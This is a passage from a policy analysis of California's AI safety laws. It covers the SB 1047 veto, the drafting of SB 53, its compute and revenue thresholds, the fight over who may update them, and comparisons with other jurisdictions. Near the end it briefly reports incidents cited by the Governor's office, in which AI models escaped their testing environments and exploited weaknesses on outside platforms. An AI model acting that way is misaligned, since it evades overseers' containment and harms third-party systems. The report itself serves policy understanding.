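As Ball had predicted, the legislature passed the bill and the Governor vetoed it. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected to using cost and computing to decide which models to regulate. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill ignored how people used a model. It would apply strict standards to a large system even for basic tasks, and it did not consider whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

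Startups had feared that the law would come to cover smaller models, whereas Newsom criticised it for leaving them out. He did not mention the power to update the thresholds in his veto message. He described the Board as a body that would "oversee the development of these models", which overstates its role, since it would have approved regulations and guidance but had no say over any particular model.

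The two complaints also called for opposite remedies. Wiener's side had added the dollar floors to assure small companies that no regulator could bring them under the bill, but those floors would have kept the agency from covering a small but dangerous model. Newsom wrote that "adaptability is critical". An agency able to lower the floors would have been more adaptable in the way he wanted, but it would also have had the power that Andreessen Horowitz had warned about.

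Casado had made much the same argument about size a month earlier. He said someone could spend a million dollars training a model on classified information and get something very dangerous, or spend a hundred million and get something harmless. He thought a narrow model built to design toxins was a bigger threat than a large general one. This is a fair objection to any test based on size alone. Mowshowitz answered in his guide that the thresholds only decided which developers had to test their models, and the results then determined how much more they had to do. He knew of no better proxy than compute for deciding who should test, since developers could easily make a model fail whatever benchmark a law relied on. His answer justifies testing large models but doesn't address the risk from small ones.

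Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before regulating, and wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if it rested on evidence. Strange Loop Canon's *AI bill vetoed, what's next* concluded that he objected to regulating a model's general capabilities instead of its uses. It also quoted his announcement that he had asked leading experts to help the state develop workable guardrails, based on a scientific analysis of where the most advanced models were heading.

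## 2025 and 2026: California leaves changes to the legislature

Newsom's experts became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener based a second bill, SB 53, on the group's recommendations, and Newsom signed it that September. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Only the legislature can change whom it covers. For two months in the summer of 2025, however, the draft bill let the Attorney General update whom it covered, a power in one respect broader than the update power in SB 1047.

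### The case for easier updating

In April 2025, two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI commented in a personal capacity on the Working Group's draft report. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) called updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy", because a fixed threshold can become both too strict and too lax, even at the same time. Models above it may turn out to be harmless, so the law burdens their developers needlessly. Models below it may become dangerous as training gets more efficient, or as developers let a model compute for longer before it answers.

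They worried that legislators would not provide for updates unless somebody championed them, and cited SB 1047 as a warning. They wrote that its final draft allowed no updates except for inflation. This is wrong, because only the dollar figures in the California Legislature's final text were limited in that way.

Their answer to the fear of overreach is more useful. They took the fear to be that an agency would use a law about extreme risks to regulate everyday chatbots, or would multiply the number of regulated models by a hundred or a thousand. Their main remedy was a purpose clause, a sentence in the statute that limits what updates may cover. One of their examples would restrict updates to the most advanced models in at least one domain and to models that substantially increase a named risk. SB 1047's instruction to target "significant risk" was a loose version of such a clause.

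Arnold and Bernardo also thought that people argued too much about the threshold. If the worry is the burden on small companies, a legislature can exempt them or give them lighter duties without changing the threshold, which is roughly what SB 53 did.

### July 2025: the Attorney General could redefine a "large developer"

Senator Scott Wiener announced the expanded bill on 9 July in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The draft applied to any "large developer", meaning anyone who had trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General would define the term by regulation, with an update every year. The original definition would stay in force until the first regulation.

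SB 1047's agency could have changed two numbers, while the draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General replace the whole test. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), prepared for a hearing on 16 July, explained that the new test could be based, for instance, on what a model can do or how much money a developer has. But the definition still had to apply to "well-resourced large developers at the frontier" of AI. If the Attorney General found that poorer developers, or ones well behind the frontier, could create substantial catastrophic risk, the draft required a report to the legislature with a proposal. The Attorney General could not have added those developers without a new law.

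This is close to what Arnold and Bernardo had asked for. It would also have addressed many of the objections startups raised in 2024, because it explicitly barred a regulator from extending the rules to them.

At the July hearing Wiener agreed to spare smaller startups by adding a second test, annual revenue above $100 million. Anthropic had recently mentioned the same figure in its proposal for a transparency law. The drafters put the revenue test into the definition that would apply before 2027, so the Attorney General could later have changed that figure as well, unlike the dollar figures in SB 1047. A startup would therefore have had to rely on the term "well-resourced", which the draft did not define.

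### September 2025: the power disappears

Amendments of 5 September removed the Attorney General's update power and directed the California Department of Technology to make recommendations to the legislature instead. The second analysis from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), written for a hearing on 11 September, lists this change among thirteen ways in which Wiener had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Others included dropping independent audits and cutting the largest penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The staff did not name the opponents who had objected to the update power or describe their argument. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, also reported that the bill grew weaker after lobbying by the technology industry.

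So the change looks like part of a bargain. Nothing in the committee's account suggests anyone had shown that the July safeguards were inadequate.

| Version | Compute limit | Money limit | Who could change the limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047, final text | 10^26 operations, or 3×10^25 for fine-tuning | Computing cost of $100 million, or $10 million for fine-tuning | Agency and Board for operations, legislature for dollars |
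| SB 53, early July 2025 | 10^26 operations | None | Attorney General from 2027 |
| SB 53, after the July hearing | 10^26 operations | $100 million in annual revenue | Attorney General from 2027 |
| SB 53, as enacted | 10^26 operations | $500 million in annual revenue, for the heavier duties only | Legislature |

The enacted law sets two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments.

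SB 53 has no separate threshold for fine-tuning, so there is none for a regulator to lower. The operation count includes both the original training run and later training, but a company becomes a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on the model. A company that adds 6×10^25 operations to someone else's model is therefore not covered. SB 53 thus settles how to treat companies that fine-tune others' models, which took SB 1047's drafters several rounds of amendments.

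### Revenue instead of training cost

SB 1047's training-cost test applied to a single model, while SB 53's revenue test applies to the company that made it. Suppose a startup with $20 million in revenue spends $300 million of its investors' money on a single training run above 10^26 operations. It would have had the full set of duties under SB 1047, but it has only the light ones under SB 53. A bank with $5 billion in revenue that spent $80 million on such a run would have been exempt from SB 1047, but it is in the top tier under SB 53.

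A company knows last year's revenue before it starts training, and outsiders can often check the figure, whereas SB 1047 relied on the developer's own estimate of average cloud prices. Counting affiliates' revenue also stops a large company from avoiding the threshold by training its models through a small subsidiary. But a developer can move into the top tier because its sales grew, even if it hasn't trained anything new.

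The Working Group had advised against tests based on developer size, warning that they could miss small companies with influential models, such as China's DeepSeek, and cover big firms from other industries that were only trying out AI. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations quoted this advice in a letter to the committee and asked it to "focus on model risk, not developer size". This is a fair criticism of the $500 million revenue threshold, but the letter overstated the threshold's effect. It described smaller developers above 10^26 operations as excluded, though they still have to report incidents. Dropping the revenue test also wouldn't cover a small company that built a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, because the compute threshold already excludes it.

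The legislature acknowledged this gap in a finding in the bill, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The July draft had assigned the Attorney General to propose that legislation. The enacted section on updating the definitions, as printed in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, does not assign the Department that task.

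### What the Department of Technology may recommend

By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the Department must recommend whether and how to update SB 53's definitions of a frontier model and of both kinds of developer. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. If a federal law or regulation adopts a definition, the Department must follow it as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow.

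The Department can propose new kinds of test as well as new numbers, but its proposals must target models and developers "at the frontier". This is a relative standard, like the "greatest risk" wording in the July 2024 text of SB 1047, so it supports raising the threshold as the largest training runs grow.

The California Department of Technology collected comments on the definitions for its first report through an online form open to anyone. It said in *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* that it would review comments received before 1 June 2026. The report's entry in the State of California's official register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing as of August 2026, and the Department does not appear to have published its recommendations since.

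The report can lead to a change only if the legislature passes a bill and the Governor signs it. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. SB 1047 would have required its agency to issue its first regulation by January 2027, a year earlier.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, still lists which companies to cover among the choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years to come.

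### New York, Illinois and the European Union

That report also credits SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. All three states' laws center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's RAISE Act began with even less room for adjustment than California's law. The California committee's staff noted in 2025, when the Act had passed both houses and was awaiting the Governor's decision, that it had no built-in way to revisit its definitions, not even an advisory report.

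The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. California leaves changes to its legislature, but the European Commission can amend the EU number through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member governments objects. The Commission can also designate a model below the number on other grounds, such as its capabilities or how many businesses use it, and a scientific panel can alert it to such models. Unlike SB 1047's update power, these powers have no cost floor, so startups would have had more reason to worry about them.

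### What has happened to 10^26

In July 2024, lawyers knew of no model that had reached 10^26 operations. A year later, SB 53's drafters included a finding that this threshold "captures the current frontier" and covers only well-funded developers that spend hundreds of millions of dollars. The committee's July amendments added the revenue test and apparently struck that finding, so the bill now set a rule for who would be covered instead of predicting it. The committee's September analysis cited a projection that by 2026 some models would use about a hundred times as much computing as models did in 2023. Starting from 10^25 operations, that would mean 10^27, ten times the threshold.

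The documents the law requires will not show how many models are now above the compute threshold, because the committee's list of what developers must publish does not include the amount of compute used in training.

If prices followed Cottier and colleagues' trend, the higher estimate of the cost of 10^26 operations would fall from $176 million in mid-2024 to about $79 million in January 2027, and Clark's would fall from $69 million to about $31 million. A shortage of chips could have kept actual prices higher.

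SB 1047 would have exempted a training run at either price. SB 53 has no minimum cost, so it covers the run, and more companies can afford one every year. Orrick told clients in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that this created a "potential for scope creep". Midha's complaint that cheaper computing would widen the law is correct for the lower tier of SB 53, although it was wrong about SB 1047 after June 2024. A startup that crosses the compute threshold has only modest duties until its revenue passes $500 million, when heavier ones apply.

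The threshold did not change. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so nobody used its power to update the threshold, and legislators deleted the Attorney General's version of that power before it took effect. We cannot tell from the projected prices whether a regulator would have lowered the threshold, raised it or left it alone.

### The agency asks for more

On 18 November 2026 the Government Operations Agency, which would have had the power to update the thresholds under SB 1047, recommended far broader powers for the state. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists mandatory standards "that all AI companies must follow", independent testing during training and deployment, and authority to order an emergency shutdown. The state could also cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors. If the baseline standards do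 apply to all AI companies, a startup could not avoid them by staying below 10^26 operations or $500 million.

Ball predicted in 2024 that the regime would grow, and these proposals broadly support that prediction, but his explanation fits less well. He imagined officials with too little to do looking for things to regulate. This agency had no such job, and the Governor's office attributes the proposals to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Calvin warned in the same debate that a state that waited would regulate harder after a scare, which is closer to what happened.

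The recommendations would presumably need new legislation. Around the start of December, Attorney General Rob Bonta and a state senator introduced their own bill to slow AI development. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) described the bill as setting "speed limits".
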